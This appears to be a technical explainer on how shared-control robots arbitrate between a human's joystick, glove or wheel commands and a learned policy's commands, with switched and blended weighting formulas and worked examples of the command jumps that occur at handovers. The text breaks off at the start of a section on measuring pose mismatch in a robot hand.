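# Switched and Blended Arbitration Between Human and Autonomous Controllers

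## Two controllers for one machine

In shared control, a person and an autonomous controller, meaning software that can drive a machine without a person, both send commands to the same machine. For example, a driver steers a car while its lane-keeping system turns the same wheel, or a surgeon guides an instrument while software filters out hand tremor. The motors can carry out only one command at a time, so the system needs a rule, which engineers call arbitration, to reduce the two commands to one.

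Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues, in *Shared Control/Autonomy*, trace the term "shared control" to NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory in the early 1970s. Much of the early work concerned robots in space, where signal delay ruled out steering by hand from the ground and the autonomy of the time was too unreliable to run unsupervised. The term "shared autonomy" followed about twenty years later, and the two now overlap so much that the review treats them as one. The review also divides these systems into parts that a designer has to choose: the form of the person's input, the autonomous controller, and the arbitration between them.

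The running example is a person with limited hand movement who wants a drink. A robot arm stands next to the person's wheelchair, a joystick is within reach, and a cup is on the table among other things. The person pushes the joystick and the arm's hand moves towards the cup. Meanwhile a policy, which is an autonomous controller learned from data, keeps computing from camera images where it would move the hand next. *SAPS* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a real set-up of this kind, in which a 40-year-old man with quadriplegia drove a robot arm in his own home, using large joysticks that he moved with his shoulders, while a policy ran at the same time.

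### The loop and the command

A computer controls the arm in a loop. It reads the sensors (joint angles, camera images, the position of the joystick), computes a command, sends it to the motors and starts again, roughly 10 to 1,000 times a second depending on the machine. Fast loops control the force of individual motors, while slow loops decide where the hand should go and often set the targets for the fast ones. Zhou and colleagues ran their real arm at 15 steps a second, or 67 milliseconds per step. Arbitration happens again at every step of the loop.

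A command is a short list of numbers that sets the machine's target for the next step. SAPS uses seven: three shift the hand, three rotate it and one works the gripper. Each command to the real arm is limited to a shift of 5 centimetres and a turn of about 9 degrees. Other systems command the joints instead of the hand. In *Assistron*, Song, Fu and colleagues (2026) convert the push on a joystick into a speed for each joint. The robot arms that Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested in *RoboColosseum* take a list of joint positions, from six numbers for a cheap single arm to fourteen for a pair of arms. Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2025) point out in *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* that the two commands being arbitrated may be forces, velocities or positions.

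The choice of command type matters most when control passes from one source to the other. With position commands, suppose the policy is commanding one hand position when the person takes over, and the person's device commands a position 8 centimetres to the left. The arm has one step to cover the gap. At 15 steps a second, that requires a speed of 1.2 metres a second, so the arm lunges unless a limit restrains it. With velocity commands, the switch might instead reverse the hand's motion from 10 centimetres a second rightward to 10 centimetres a second leftward. This jolts the arm, but the hand has no gap in position to cover. Torque commands set how hard each joint pushes. A sudden change in torque changes the acceleration at once and the speed only over the following steps. If the commanded torque is zero, the arm sags unless something adds enough torque to support its weight.

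In the trials of *Hand-in-the-Loop* (2026), an operator's hand pose drove the fingers of a robot hand, and the operator repeatedly took over from a policy in the middle of a grasp. The operator's fingers did not match the robot's at that moment, so switching directly to the operator's pose often made the robot drop its tool or let go of a drill's trigger.

### What the person has to work with

Hagenow and colleagues counted input devices in 195 research papers from 2020 to 2024. Joysticks, gamepads, keyboards and similar direct controls were the most common, with 54 papers. Haptic devices, which push back against the user's hand, appeared in 44, and in another 30 the person took hold of the robot itself. Signals from the body, such as the electrical activity of muscles or the brain, were used in 23, gestures or hand tracking in 18, and language in only four.

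These devices differ in whether they have a resting value, which matters for arbitration. A joystick with a spring returns to the centre when the person lets go, so the centre position can represent no command. A motion-tracked glove has no resting value. It outputs a hand posture for as long as someone wears it, so the designer needs a button, a pedal or some other signal to mark when the wearer means to be in control. A steering wheel falls in between, because a hand resting on it still exerts some force.

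Most of them also supply fewer numbers than the arm needs. In *Evaluation of a Vision-Guided Shared-Control Robotic Arm System with Power Wheelchair Users* (Styler, Deng et al., 2025), twelve wheelchair users had a two-axis joystick to control an arm that needed seven numbers. The usual workaround is to divide the arm's movements into modes and press a button to get from each to the next. One mode slides the hand over the table, another raises it and rolls the wrist, a third tilts and turns the wrist, and a fourth opens and closes the gripper. Reaching for a cup becomes a sequence of short movements with presses in between. Participants said their two main difficulties were telling the two wrist modes apart and judging depth.

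Body signals are harder still. Farhadi and colleagues describe them as noisy, low in bandwidth, and variable both between people and within the same person. A command decoded from muscle activity may reflect the right intention but still point the hand several degrees off. Such errors are the context for another of Hagenow and colleagues' counts, where the main benefit to the person in 111 of the 195 papers was an improved version of their own input, well ahead of saving them time or reducing how much input they had to give.

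### Learned policies and action chunks

The other command comes from the autonomous controller. In older systems this was often a planner, which computed a path from the position of the cup and a model of the arm. Planners work well as long as both are accurate. A learned policy does not use an explicit model. Its developers record many demonstrations, usually by steering the robot remotely, and fit a neural network that maps sensor readings to the demonstrator's next action.

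A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a large policy of this kind. It takes camera images and an instruction in words, such as "pick up the blue cup", and outputs movements. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) explains that developers build VLAs on models already trained on images and text, which is why a VLA can respond to objects and phrases that never occurred in the robot demonstrations. This also makes VLAs large, with billions of parameters, and slow compared with the control loop. The VLA π0 is meant for a loop of 50 steps a second, which leaves 20 milliseconds per step, but the preparatory part of its computation alone takes 46 milliseconds on a powerful graphics card.

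So the model outputs an action chunk, a sequence of future actions, and the robot executes some of them before the next chunk arrives. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a VLA Reactive?*, varied how far ahead the VLA π0.5 predicted on two simulated benchmarks with moving objects and found that about one second worked best on both. Besides giving the model time to compute, chunking can improve performance. Work cited in *ODE Policy* (2026) found that executing a chunk without looking again often beats updating the action at every observation, whereas in classical control a faster loop is generally better. Li and colleagues found one reason why frequent updates can fail. One version of their policy produced almost no movement in the first steps of each chunk. When they made it replan sooner, the scene had barely changed, so it predicted the same slow start again and the robot made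 little progress.

Chunks become outdated, though. If the cup moves, the arm continues for a while towards where the cup was. Joining one chunk to the next is also difficult. Black and colleagues give the example of an arm approaching an obstacle, where the old chunk passes above it and the new one passes below. A robot that simply switches from one to the other moves violently partway through. Their remedy, real-time chunking, computes the new chunk while the old one is still running, holds fixed the actions that the robot will execute in the meantime, and fills in the rest to be consistent with them. An arm can therefore jerk even when nobody is at the joystick, and any account of what happens when a person joins in has to allow for that.

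Chunking also means that the person and the policy react at different speeds. On Zhou and colleagues' real arm, the policy delivered eight actions at a time, about half a second of motion, while the software read the joystick at every step. If the person nudges the hand to the left just after a chunk begins, the policy cannot respond for about half a second, because the rest of the chunk was computed from a picture taken before the nudge.

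### Why keep both

Autonomous controllers do very well on tasks they were trained on. In a pilot on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, a humanoid robot sorted metal brackets into containers with a 96% success rate, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). Nguyen and colleagues trained five vision-language-action models (VLAs) on the same 100 demonstrations of each task. The best policy on each of three robot arm set-ups succeeded in 82% to 94% of trials, but on a walking humanoid none of the five completed any task.

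The figures fall steeply without that preparation. Nguyen and colleagues also ran 5,699 comparisons at 124 sites, including homes, offices and food courts, on tasks that evaluators made up from whatever was at hand. No system succeeded in more than 13% of its attempts in any category of task. Success rates were higher in other tests. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that the robot maker Figure reached 56% on household tasks in 30 homes new to its humanoids. In *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), the general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra solved 57.1% of a set of simulated tasks, compared with 28.0% for the best VLA. The tests differ too much to rank their results against each other. The rates are rising quickly, but all are still too low for a task such as handing someone a full cup.

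The failures can have small causes. Zhou and colleagues tested π0.5 on a simulated task it performed well, picking up a packet of cream cheese and putting it in a basket. When they moved the packet 15 centimetres or more from its usual place, success dropped to 22.9%. Song and colleagues found that failures clustered around contact: the policy went to the right object, then missed the grip or let go too early. In one run it picked up a pen that belonged in a red cup, lost sight of the cup, and began to open the gripper in mid-air. In another it stayed at a drawer it had just opened, although the user had already asked for the next job. A person at the joystick corrected both within moments because they knew what the task required.

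The human contributes that knowledge, and it makes a large difference. In Song and colleagues' tidying task, 17 novices using only the joystick completed 96.3% of the work on average, while the VLA, following their spoken instructions without the joystick, completed 13.7%. But manual control is slow and requires constant attention. On a simulated kitchen benchmark with a 12-second limit per task, Zhou and colleagues found that manual control completed 47% of the tasks, and 87% when they tripled the limit. The policy alone completed 91% within the original 12 seconds. Which controller is better depends on the task, and in an ordinary kitchen, moving a cup can make a familiar task unfamiliar.

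Better policies would weaken this argument for a human in the loop, but not Farhadi and colleagues' argument that the person should lead the team because the goal is theirs and because leading preserves their sense of agency. Users seem to agree at least some of the time. Styler and colleagues' system let the wheelchair user make the large movements and then start an automatic routine for the delicate part. It lowered the reported workload on both kitchen tasks, but five of the twelve participants preferred the plain joystick, while six preferred the shared system. The man in Zhou and colleagues' home trial also ranked the plain joystick first, though he was an expert with robot arms, so his preference may not be typical.

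Suppose the person with the joystick has let the policy carry the hand most of the way across the table. The hand is heading a little to the right, towards a glass beside the cup, and the policy still has several actions left to run in its current chunk. The person sees the hand going off course and pushes left. The arm's next movement depends on whether arbitration gives the person full control or mixes the two commands, on what kind of command the arm takes, and on how far apart the two commands are. A second later the hand is lined up with the cup and the person lets go. What does the arm do at the instant the person touches the joystick, and at the instant they let go?

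## Switched and blended arbitration defined

What the arm does at either instant depends largely on a single number. The common formula for arbitration, which the computer applies at every step of the loop, is

executed command = α × autonomous command + (1 − α) × human command

Here α is the arbitration weight, the autonomous controller's share of the executed command. The arm follows only the policy when α is 1 and only the joystick when α is 0. Suppose the policy is still moving the arm toward the glass and commands 2 centimetres right and 2 forward, while the person pushes the joystick to command 4 centimetres left. With α at 0.5, the hand moves 1 centimetre left and 1 forward. With α at 0.75, it moves half a centimetre right and 1.5 forward, even though the person is pushing left.

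In switched arbitration, α is always 0 or 1, so the arm follows only one source's command at each step. In blended arbitration, α can be anywhere from 0 to 1, so both commands can act at once.

The formula only makes sense for two commands of the same kind. Averaging a joystick speed with a list of joint positions gives a meaningless number. Yousefi, Chen and Sharf (2023), in *Hierarchical Planning and Policy Shaping Shared Autonomy for Articulated Robots*, list this as a drawback of the approach, since the two signals may differ in nature and meaning. In SAPS, the home and laboratory system from the previous section, Zhou and colleagues give both commands the same form and scale before mixing them. They apply the formula only to the six numbers that move the hand. Control of the gripper is switched, even in the versions of SAPS that blend the hand's motion. The person can open or close the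 gripper, and on the real arm the policy then cannot change it for five seconds.

### From sharing and trading to a formula

Sheridan and Verplank (1978) drew this distinction before the formula existed, in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, which is about remotely controlled underwater machines. They called it sharing control when a person and a computer work on the same task at the same time, and trading control when they work on it at different times. According to Hagenow and colleagues, engineers of the period treated both as kinds of supervisory control, in which a person directs a computer that does some or all of the controlling.

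These definitions describe a division of work but don't specify how the machine combines two simultaneous commands. They also depend on the time scale. If a person and a computer took turns every tenth of a second, an observer would probably say they were working at the same time, but a log of the motor commands would show strict alternation.

De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022) later narrowed the meaning of "sharing" in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*. They complain that even experts use "shared control" for any arrangement in which the automation is imperfect and the human matters, although many such arrangements are traded control, with the human watching while the automation works. They adopt a stricter test, under which the human and the automation must jointly perform a task that either could, in the right conditions, perform alone. A collision warning fails the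 test because the driver still does all the steering and braking. The computer that stabilises certain military aircraft also fails, because no pilot could do its job by hand.

Dragan and Srinivasa gave the field its common formula, which they called policy blending, in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation* (2012) and developed it further in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (2013). Their method has two parts, prediction and arbitration. The robot first predicts which of a set of candidate objects the person wants. The simplest predictor picks the object closest to the position the person is commanding. A better one considers the whole path so far and rules out objects for which that path would be a long detour. The robot then works out how it would move towards the predicted object, and that movement becomes the autonomous command in the formula.

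Dragan and Srinivasa let α depend on the situation, and proposed that it should depend above all on the robot's confidence in its prediction. One measure of confidence they used is

c = max(0, 1 − d/D)

where d is the distance to the predicted object and D is a distance beyond which the robot has no confidence at all. If D is 40 centimetres, confidence is 0.25 when the cup is 30 centimetres away and 0.75 when it is 10 centimetres away. They then compared two ways of turning confidence into α. In the timid mode α rises with confidence but levels off below 1, so the robot never takes over fully. In the aggressive mode the robot takes charge as soon as confidence passes a threshold.

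Many earlier designs are special cases of blending. Some systems push a robot away from obstacles with a simulated repulsive force, and Dragan and Srinivasa treat these as blends with a constant α. Others, called virtual fixtures, pull the user's movement onto a fixed path, and α is the strength of the pull. They note that when the robot can do the whole task by itself, arbitration is usually a switch between fully manual and fully autonomous control.

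Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Natural Gradient Shared Control*, describe switching mathematically as blending whose arbitration function is a step. They sort the field into three groups. In control switching, assistance is all or nothing. In direct blending, the system combines the two commands through an arbitration function, which may be a straight line, an S-shaped curve, a hand-tuned rule or something learned from data. In indirect blending, the system finds the command to execute by solving an optimisation problem. As an indication of how common these are, 41 of the 195 papers counted by Hagenow and colleagues used optimisation, 32 used input blending and 12 used traded control, although one paper can fall under several headings.

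Dragan and Srinivasa also asked whether blending could trap the arm. If u is the movement the person commands and p is the movement the policy commands, the arm stands still when (1 − α)u + αp = 0, which means that p points exactly opposite to u and is (1 − α)/α times as long. They proved that the person can escape by pushing in another direction unless the policy opposes every possible push with exactly the right strength, or commands no movement while α stays at 1 whatever the person does. Outside these two cases, the person can always make the arm move, but not necessarily where they want. If α stays at 0.5 and the policy commands full speed to the right, a full push to the left only stops the hand.

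### Which values α takes, and how it changes

Describing switching as a step function confuses which values α can take with how α changes over time. The step in Oh and colleagues' description relates α to another variable, such as the robot's confidence, and does not by itself describe α over time. Even if α is a smooth function of confidence, it can change suddenly when confidence does, for instance when the robot revises its guess about which object the person wants. Likewise, a rule that settles at α = 0.5 may get there from α = 1 in a single step.

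*BlenDAgger* (Smith, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests whether blending gives better training data when a person corrects a robot's mistakes. It compares a blended rule with one that gives the person full control during each correction. The blended rule changes α gradually, setting it at each step to the average of its previous value and the target value. The experiment applies the same smoothing to the full-control rule at the start of each correction, because an abrupt change in α could otherwise have caused any difference in results. When the person takes over, α falls from 1 to 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on towards 0. The full-control rule settles only at 0 or 1, but it mixes both commands for a few steps on the way. By the strict definition, it is blended during those steps and switched the rest of the time.

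### The three rules of SAPS

Zhou and colleagues tested three arbitration rules, which they called Takeover, Blending and Cosine. All three first check whether the person is giving any input by comparing the overall size of the six-number human command (the square root of the sum of the squares) with an activity threshold of 0.001, which is a thousandth of a full push along one axis. If the command is no larger than that, α is 1 and the policy has full control. The rules differ only above the threshold.

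Takeover sets α to 0. Blending sets α to 0.5, however hard the person pushes and in whatever direction. Cosine makes α depend on how well the two commands agree:

α = 1 / (1 + e^(−6 cos θ))

where θ is the angle between the human command and the policy's command. The cosine of that angle is 1 when the commands point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. The formula is a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and the 6 sets how steep it is.

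| Rule | α with no input | Same direction (0°) | 60° apart | 90° apart | 120° apart | Opposed (180°) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Blending | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Cosine | 1 | 0.998 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.002 |

By the definitions above, Takeover is switched and the other two are blended, but all three change α abruptly when the input crosses the threshold. Under Blending, α drops from 1 to 0.5 in a single time step and returns to 1 just as abruptly when the person lets go. Zhou and colleagues describe Cosine's transitions as smooth and continuous, which is accurate while the person keeps pushing and the angle between the two commands changes gradually. When the person first touches the joystick, though, α jumps from 1 to whatever value the angle gives. It hardly changes if the person pushes the same way as the policy, but it drops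 almost to 0 if they push the opposite way, which makes Cosine nearly the same as Takeover. Most corrections are closer to the second case, because people usually intervene when they disagree with the robot.

Because its curve is steep, Cosine is more like a switch than its name suggests. Between 60° and 120°, α falls from 0.95 to 0.05, so over most of the range one side or the other has nearly all the authority. The names are also a poor guide to performance. In Zhou and colleagues' user study, Cosine had the highest success rate in simulation and Takeover had the highest on the real arm.

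The angle in the formula depends on rotation as well as movement, because three of the six numbers in each command are for rotation. Suppose the policy only turns the wrist and the person only pushes left. The commands share no axis, so the cosine is 0 and α is 0.5. The arm makes half the sideways movement the person asked for and turns the wrist at half speed, although the commands do not conflict. Once the push is above the threshold, its strength does not affect α.

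Smith and colleagues' rule differs on both points. It computes a separate α for each of three groups of axes (movement across the table, movement up and down, and rotation), and it treats a harder push as a request for more control. For each group, the target α is the product of two S-shaped curves, one for how well the two commands agree and one for how familiar the scene is to the policy. A stronger push lowers both curves. If the commands agree perfectly and the scene is entirely familiar, the target α is about 0.91 for a fifth of a full push, 0.25 for half a push, and practically 0 for a full push. A person can therefore take complete control by pushing hard, whatever the policy is doing, which SAPS's Blending rule does not allow.

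### Who starts the handover

Two systems can use the same values of α but differ in who decides when α changes. In SAPS the person decides without a separate signal, because moving the joystick starts a takeover and letting go starts a release.

*HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) trained a driving policy through human-gated correction, in which a person supervised the policy and took over when it seemed about to make a mistake. Its formula is the common one with α restricted to 0 and 1, but it uses a gate g = 1 − α, which is 1 when the human is in control. On a real car, the supervisor took over by turning the steering wheel and gave control back by pressing a button, so a pause in steering, unlike a pause at the joystick in SAPS, did not return control to the policy.

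Kelly and colleagues designed this gate in response to an older training method, DAgger, in which neither the expert nor the learner decides when control changes hands. At every step, DAgger randomly executes either the expert's command or the learner's. α is always 0 or 1, so this is purely switched arbitration. In Kelly and colleagues' driving experiment, the expert's chance of being in control was 85% in the first round of training and fell in each later round. At 85%, control changes hands on about a quarter of all steps. They suspected that the resulting lag between steering and response led experts to steer differently and spoiled the data. Their own method gives the expert uninterrupted control for as long as the expert wants it.

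In robot-gated training, as *Physical AI* (2026) describes it, the policy itself asks a person to take over when it meets an unfamiliar situation or estimates that it is unlikely to finish the task. Its example, ThriftyDAgger, measures unfamiliarity by how much several versions of the policy disagree. The person doesn't have to watch constantly, but only if the robot's estimates of novelty and risk are accurate. Hagenow and colleagues describe the reverse, which they compare to autocomplete. The robot watches the person's movements and takes over once it is confident that it can finish the task alone.

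*Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* (Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin, 2019) distinguishes human-initiative systems, in which only the operator can change who is in control, from mixed-initiative systems, in which the software can change it too. The robots explored disaster-response test areas, and the operator either drove with a joypad or clicked a destination on a map for the robot to reach by itself. In the mixed-initiative version, software monitored the robot's performance and could switch modes without being asked. On a real robot, this led to conflicts over control between the operator and the software, which cannot happen in a human-initiative system.

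When a safety system takes control, the software starts the handover. Automatic emergency braking normally keeps α at 0 for the brakes, then sets it to 1 when a collision is imminent, overriding the driver. De Winter and colleagues call this traded control. But Chiou and colleagues classify a similar function on mobile robots, where software steps in to prevent collisions while the operator drives, as a form of shared control, because the operating mode does not change. The formula settles most of this disagreement. Arbitration is switched if the software completely replaces the person's command, however briefly, and blended if it only alters the command enough to avoid the obstacle, which leaves the person some influence. Oh and colleagues make much the same distinction, listing one safety method by Broad and colleagues under switching and another, which modifies the person's command, under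 indirect blending.

### Splitting the axes

Sometimes the person controls some of the machine's movements and the software controls the rest. Hagenow and colleagues call this divisible control and found it in 10 of the 195 papers they reviewed. Farhadi and colleagues give the example of a person who positions a robot's hand while the robot controls the hand's orientation or grip force. Smith and colleagues cite a system in which the person moves the arm and a policy controls the fingers.

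In the formula, α becomes a list with one value, 0 or 1, for each axis. The 1978 definitions and the formula lead to different classifications here. The human and computer work on the same task at the same time, which Sheridan and Verplank call sharing, but no axis ever receives a mixture of their commands. A fixed split also involves no handover, because the designer assigns the axes in advance and the assignment doesn't change while the machine is running. A person who dislikes how the robot turns the cup can't correct it with the joystick unless the system provides a way to take over rotation.

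Splits can be combined with the other schemes, so one machine may need several labels. De Winter and colleagues describe a driver whose car helps steer by applying force to the wheel. If the driver controls the speed, steering is shared and speed is manual. If adaptive cruise control keeps the distance to the car in front, steering is still shared and speed is traded.

### Haptic shared control

In SAPS the mixing happens in software and the joystick does not push back, so the person sees the result only when the arm moves. In haptic shared control, the human and the automation both apply force to the same control, such as a steering wheel, and each can sense the other's force. The steering wheel's connection to the car's wheels does not change. De Winter and colleagues note that simple versions are already on the market as lane-keeping systems that nudge the steering wheel while the driver's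 hands are on it.

No line of code needs to compute α here, but one can still calculate it. Suppose, as a simplification, that the driver's arms and the motor each act like a spring that pulls the wheel towards its own preferred angle. Call the stiffness of the arms k_h and that of the motor k_a. The wheel comes to rest where the two pulls cancel, at

wheel angle = α × motor's angle + (1 − α) × driver's angle, with α = k_a / (k_a + k_h)

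This is the common formula with α set by relative stiffness. If the motor pulls towards 6 degrees, the driver wants 0, and both are equally stiff, the wheel settles at 3 degrees. If the driver tenses up and becomes three times as stiff as the motor, it settles at 1.5 degrees. Dragan and Srinivasa likewise treat the stiffness of a virtual fixture as its arbitration weight.

Haptic shared control is therefore blended, and α normally changes only as fast as the driver's muscles do. The driver starts to take over by gripping harder and to release control by relaxing, with no threshold in between. Some robot arms work the same way, with the person correcting the robot by pushing on it. Smith and colleagues note that such systems never compute an explicit arbitration between the two actions, so the designer cannot simply choose α, which depends partly on how strong the person is and how firmly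 they hold on.

### Computing the autonomous command from the human's

The common formula assumes two complete commands, one from the person and one from the software. Yousefi and colleagues call this a parallel arrangement. In the series arrangement, which they call policy shaping, the software takes the human command as one of its inputs, and only the software's output reaches the robot. Oh and colleagues use the term indirect blending for much the same idea. They describe one such method, by Reddy and colleagues, in which the software uses a learned estimate to rate the available actions and the robot takes the one closest to the person's suggestion, even if another rates somewhat higher. If the person steers towards a spot just left of the cup, the robot might move to the cup. Yousefi and colleagues report that series methods avoid mixing unlike signals but take more computation, and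 that users find them less comfortable even in some cases where they perform better.

A similar approach exists for VLAs. According to Zhou and colleagues, Song and colleagues' Assistron uses the person's command to guide how the VLA generates its actions, whereas SAPS does not change that process and mixes only its output.

Some recent systems combine both ideas. *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (2026) uses "arbitration" only for how much authority each side gets, and "policy blending" for how their commands are combined. The system estimates how likely the operator is to want each object and divides authority according to the entropy, or spread, of those probabilities. It then computes the command by solving an optimisation problem that plans several steps ahead. Authority shifts as the estimate becomes more or less certain, without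 anyone starting a handover in the usual sense.

Instead of using α, Oh and colleagues' own method multiplies the human command at each step by a matrix based on how sharply the autonomous policy changes direction around the robot's current position. In open space, where the policy changes little, the person's command goes through roughly unchanged. Near an obstacle or a goal, where the policy changes quickly, the matrix stretches the command along some directions and shrinks it along others, so a push towards the edge of an obstacle becomes a push around it. If the person lets go of the joystick, the human command is zero, so the product is also zero and the robot stops. Under all three SAPS rules, letting go gives the policy full control.

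## When a human input appears

Just before the person touches the joystick, α is 1 and the arm carries out the policy's command, a. One step later the software registers a human command, h, and lowers α to a new value, α₊. The arbitration formula now gives α₊a + (1 − α₊)h. Subtracting the old command, a, leaves the command jump, which is the change in the executed command from one step to the next at a handover:

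command jump = (1 − α₊) × (h − a)

The first factor is the authority that moves to the person, and the second is the disagreement, meaning the difference between the two commands at that instant. If either is zero, so is the jump. A person who pushes the joystick exactly the way the policy is already moving the hand can take over completely without changing the arm's motion. A blended rule still jumps whenever the commands differ. In the earlier example, the policy commanded 2 centimetres right and 2 forward while the person pushed 4 left, a disagreement of 6.3 centimetres per step. A full switch changes the command by that whole amount, and a blend with α₊ at 0.5 changes it by 3.2. Because most takeovers are corrections, the disagreement tends to be large when authority moves.

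The derivation treats the policy's command as constant over the two steps. If it changes from a to a′, the executed command changes by an extra a′ − a, which would have happened without the person. This extra term is usually small within an action chunk, but it can exceed the effect of the handover where two chunks meet. The two effects can't be separated using only a log of executed commands, so the software also has to record the policy's proposed command. *I3L* (Ai, Luey and colleagues, 2026) records it at every step while people correct household robots.

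### The jump under the SAPS rules

The formula lets us work out what the three SAPS rules do at a takeover. Suppose the hand can move in two directions, and the policy commands (1, 0), which is full speed to the right with no forward movement. On the real arm used by Zhou and colleagues, full speed is 75 centimetres a second. The table gives the size of the command jump, in units of full speed, for four pushes.

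| Person's push | Disagreement | Takeover | Blending | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full push forward (0, 1) | 1.41 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Full push left (−1, 0) | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Half push right (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.001 |
| Brush forward (0, just over 0.001) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The push to the left is the clearest example of a correction. Takeover reverses the command from full speed right to full speed left in one step, a change of 1.5 metres a second. Cosine does almost the same. Blending halves the change, but the arm stops instead of moving left.

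The half push to the right is another case where a small jump can mislead. The person may be pushing gently to slow the hand down as it nears the cup. Takeover drops the hand to half speed, and Blending drops it to three quarters. Cosine compares only the directions of the two commands, which match exactly, so it leaves the hand at 99.9% of its former speed. The jump is tiny, but the person's request has almost no effect.

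These are all changes in the command. The hand's actual motion changes more gradually than the table suggests, because the arm has mass and its lower-level controllers take time to respond.

### The lightest touch

In the last row of the table, the person accidentally brushes the stick, pushing it just past the activity threshold of 0.001. Under Takeover, the executed command becomes (0, 0.001), so the arm nearly stops. Stopping from 75 centimetres per second in one 67-millisecond step requires a deceleration of about 11 metres per second squared, slightly more than gravity. Blending halves the speed. Under Cosine, the result depends on the direction of the push. A forward push halves the speed, a push to the right has almost no effect, and a push to the left nearly stops the arm.

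Such a small input has a large effect because the disagreement h − a approaches −a, the policy's whole command with its sign reversed, as h shrinks towards zero. The jump therefore approaches (1 − α₊) times the policy's current speed. Raising the threshold would make fewer accidental touches count as input, but it wouldn't prevent the jump. With a threshold of 0.1, a sideways push of 0.11 under Takeover would still produce a jump of 1.0.

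The jump shrinks with the touch only if α₊ approaches 1 as the push approaches zero. The simplest rule that does this sets the person's share, 1 − α, equal to the size of the push, m, up to a maximum of 1. The executed command is then (1 − m)a + mh, and the jump is m times the disagreement, so a slightly harder touch no longer produces a sudden change at any point. For a forward push against the same policy command of (1, 0), a push of 0.001 gives a jump of 0.001, a push of 0.1 gives 0.10, a half push gives 0.56 and a full push gives 1.41.

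A full push that arrives all at once still causes as large a jump as it does under Takeover, but a real stick takes time to travel. Suppose it moves from the centre to its forward stop in three steps over a fifth of a second, with readings of one third, two thirds and one. Under Takeover, the first step causes a jump of 1.05, because the policy's whole motion disappears as soon as the stick leaves the centre. Under the proportional rule, the three changes are 0.35, 0.47 and 0.65. The person ends up with full control in either case.

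This rule makes gentle pushes very weak because the stick's reading sets both the person's command and the person's share. A half push forward adds a quarter of the hand's full forward speed to half of the policy's motion. A designer can strengthen gentle pushes somewhat by letting the person's share reach 1 earlier, say at a fifth of a full push, but the command then changes five times as steeply with stick position over that first fifth.

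Making α depend on the size of the push does not by itself remove the jump. Smith and colleagues' rule does this, yet a very light push at right angles to the policy's motion gives a target α of about 0.007, even when the scene is entirely familiar to the policy. That is a nearly complete handover, and their smoothing only spreads it over several steps. A light push in the policy's direction gives a target of 0.99. To remove the jump, the target would have to approach 1 for light pushes in every direction.

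Two published systems avoid the problem in different ways. In *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (2025), the joystick sets the speed of the robot's hand, and blending affects only the direction. The robot stays still until the person moves the stick, so the executed command starts from zero and a light touch produces a slow movement. The person has to keep the stick deflected for the whole task, except when the hand is very close to its goal, so this design lacks the periods of unattended motion that SAPS provides.

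*Trading Transparency for Stability* (2026) studies an operator who remotely opens the doors of furniture that is not fixed in place. The operator is in control from the start, and the software intervenes when the operator commands a force that the contact cannot carry. It blends in a second command that removes the excess force and keeps the rest, with α set by how far the operator exceeds the limit. The paper proves that α is continuous and gives a bound on how steeply it can rise as the excess grows. The bound is looser when the permitted force is small, so a tight limit can still bring the software in rather quickly.

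### When the robot copies a pose

Many operators of robot hands wear a motion-tracked glove, which has no resting value, unlike a joystick. The robot copies the posture of their fingers, so h is a position even when the operator is still.

Suppose the policy has closed the robot's index finger to 60 degrees around the handle of a drill, while the operator, watching with a relaxed hand, has the same finger at 20 degrees. When the operator presses the pedal to take over, the software commands 20 degrees, the robot's finger opens by 40 degrees in one step and the drill falls. The operator did not move the finger or intend to let go. The 40-degree difference came only from how the operator happened to be holding a hand that was not yet in control. Blending with α₊ at 0.5 would open the robot's finger to 40 degrees, which would probably drop the drill too.

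The common remedy is to copy the operator's movement since the takeover and ignore the posture they started from. This is a relative, or anchored, mapping:

robot's target now = robot's pose at takeover + (operator's pose now − operator's pose at takeover)

At the instant of takeover the bracket is zero, so the target equals the robot's current pose. If the operator then bends their finger from 20 to 25 degrees, the robot's finger moves from 60 to 65. Authority passes entirely to the operator as α goes from 1 to 0 in one step, but the robot does not jump because the mapping sets the disagreement at that instant to zero.

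The choice of anchor pose affects whether the robot keeps its grip. A position-controlled robot finger grips an object because its target lies slightly beyond the object's surface, and the motor pushes harder the further the finger is from its target. Anchoring at the finger's measured angle removes this gap, so the finger loses its grip. *EgoWild2Dex* (Lin, Wen and colleagues, 2026) anchors at the last commanded value, which keeps the gap.

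An anchored mapping does not prevent a sudden change in speed. Suppose the policy is moving the arm at 30 centimetres a second, or 2 centimetres per step at 15 steps a second, when the operator takes over and keeps still. The target stays at the anchor, so the arm doesn't leap, but it has to stop. The lightest touch produces the same jump in speed under SAPS's Takeover rule. Anchoring cannot remove it because the policy and the operator are commanding different speeds.

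The system in *Real-Time Operator Takeover for Visuomotor Diffusion Policy Training* (Moletta, Welle and colleagues, 2025) has only this kind of jump. The operator takes over by pressing the side trigger on a virtual-reality controller. Both the policy and the controller command velocities, so the robot never has to reach a distant hand pose.

### Measuring the jump in a robot hand

*Hand-in-the-Loop* measures the pose mismatch most directly. Its robot has two arms with seven joints each and two hands with 21 joints each. The operator wears gloves that track the fingers, and a virtual-reality controller strapped to the back of each glove tracks the wrist. The operator presses a foot pedal to intervene.

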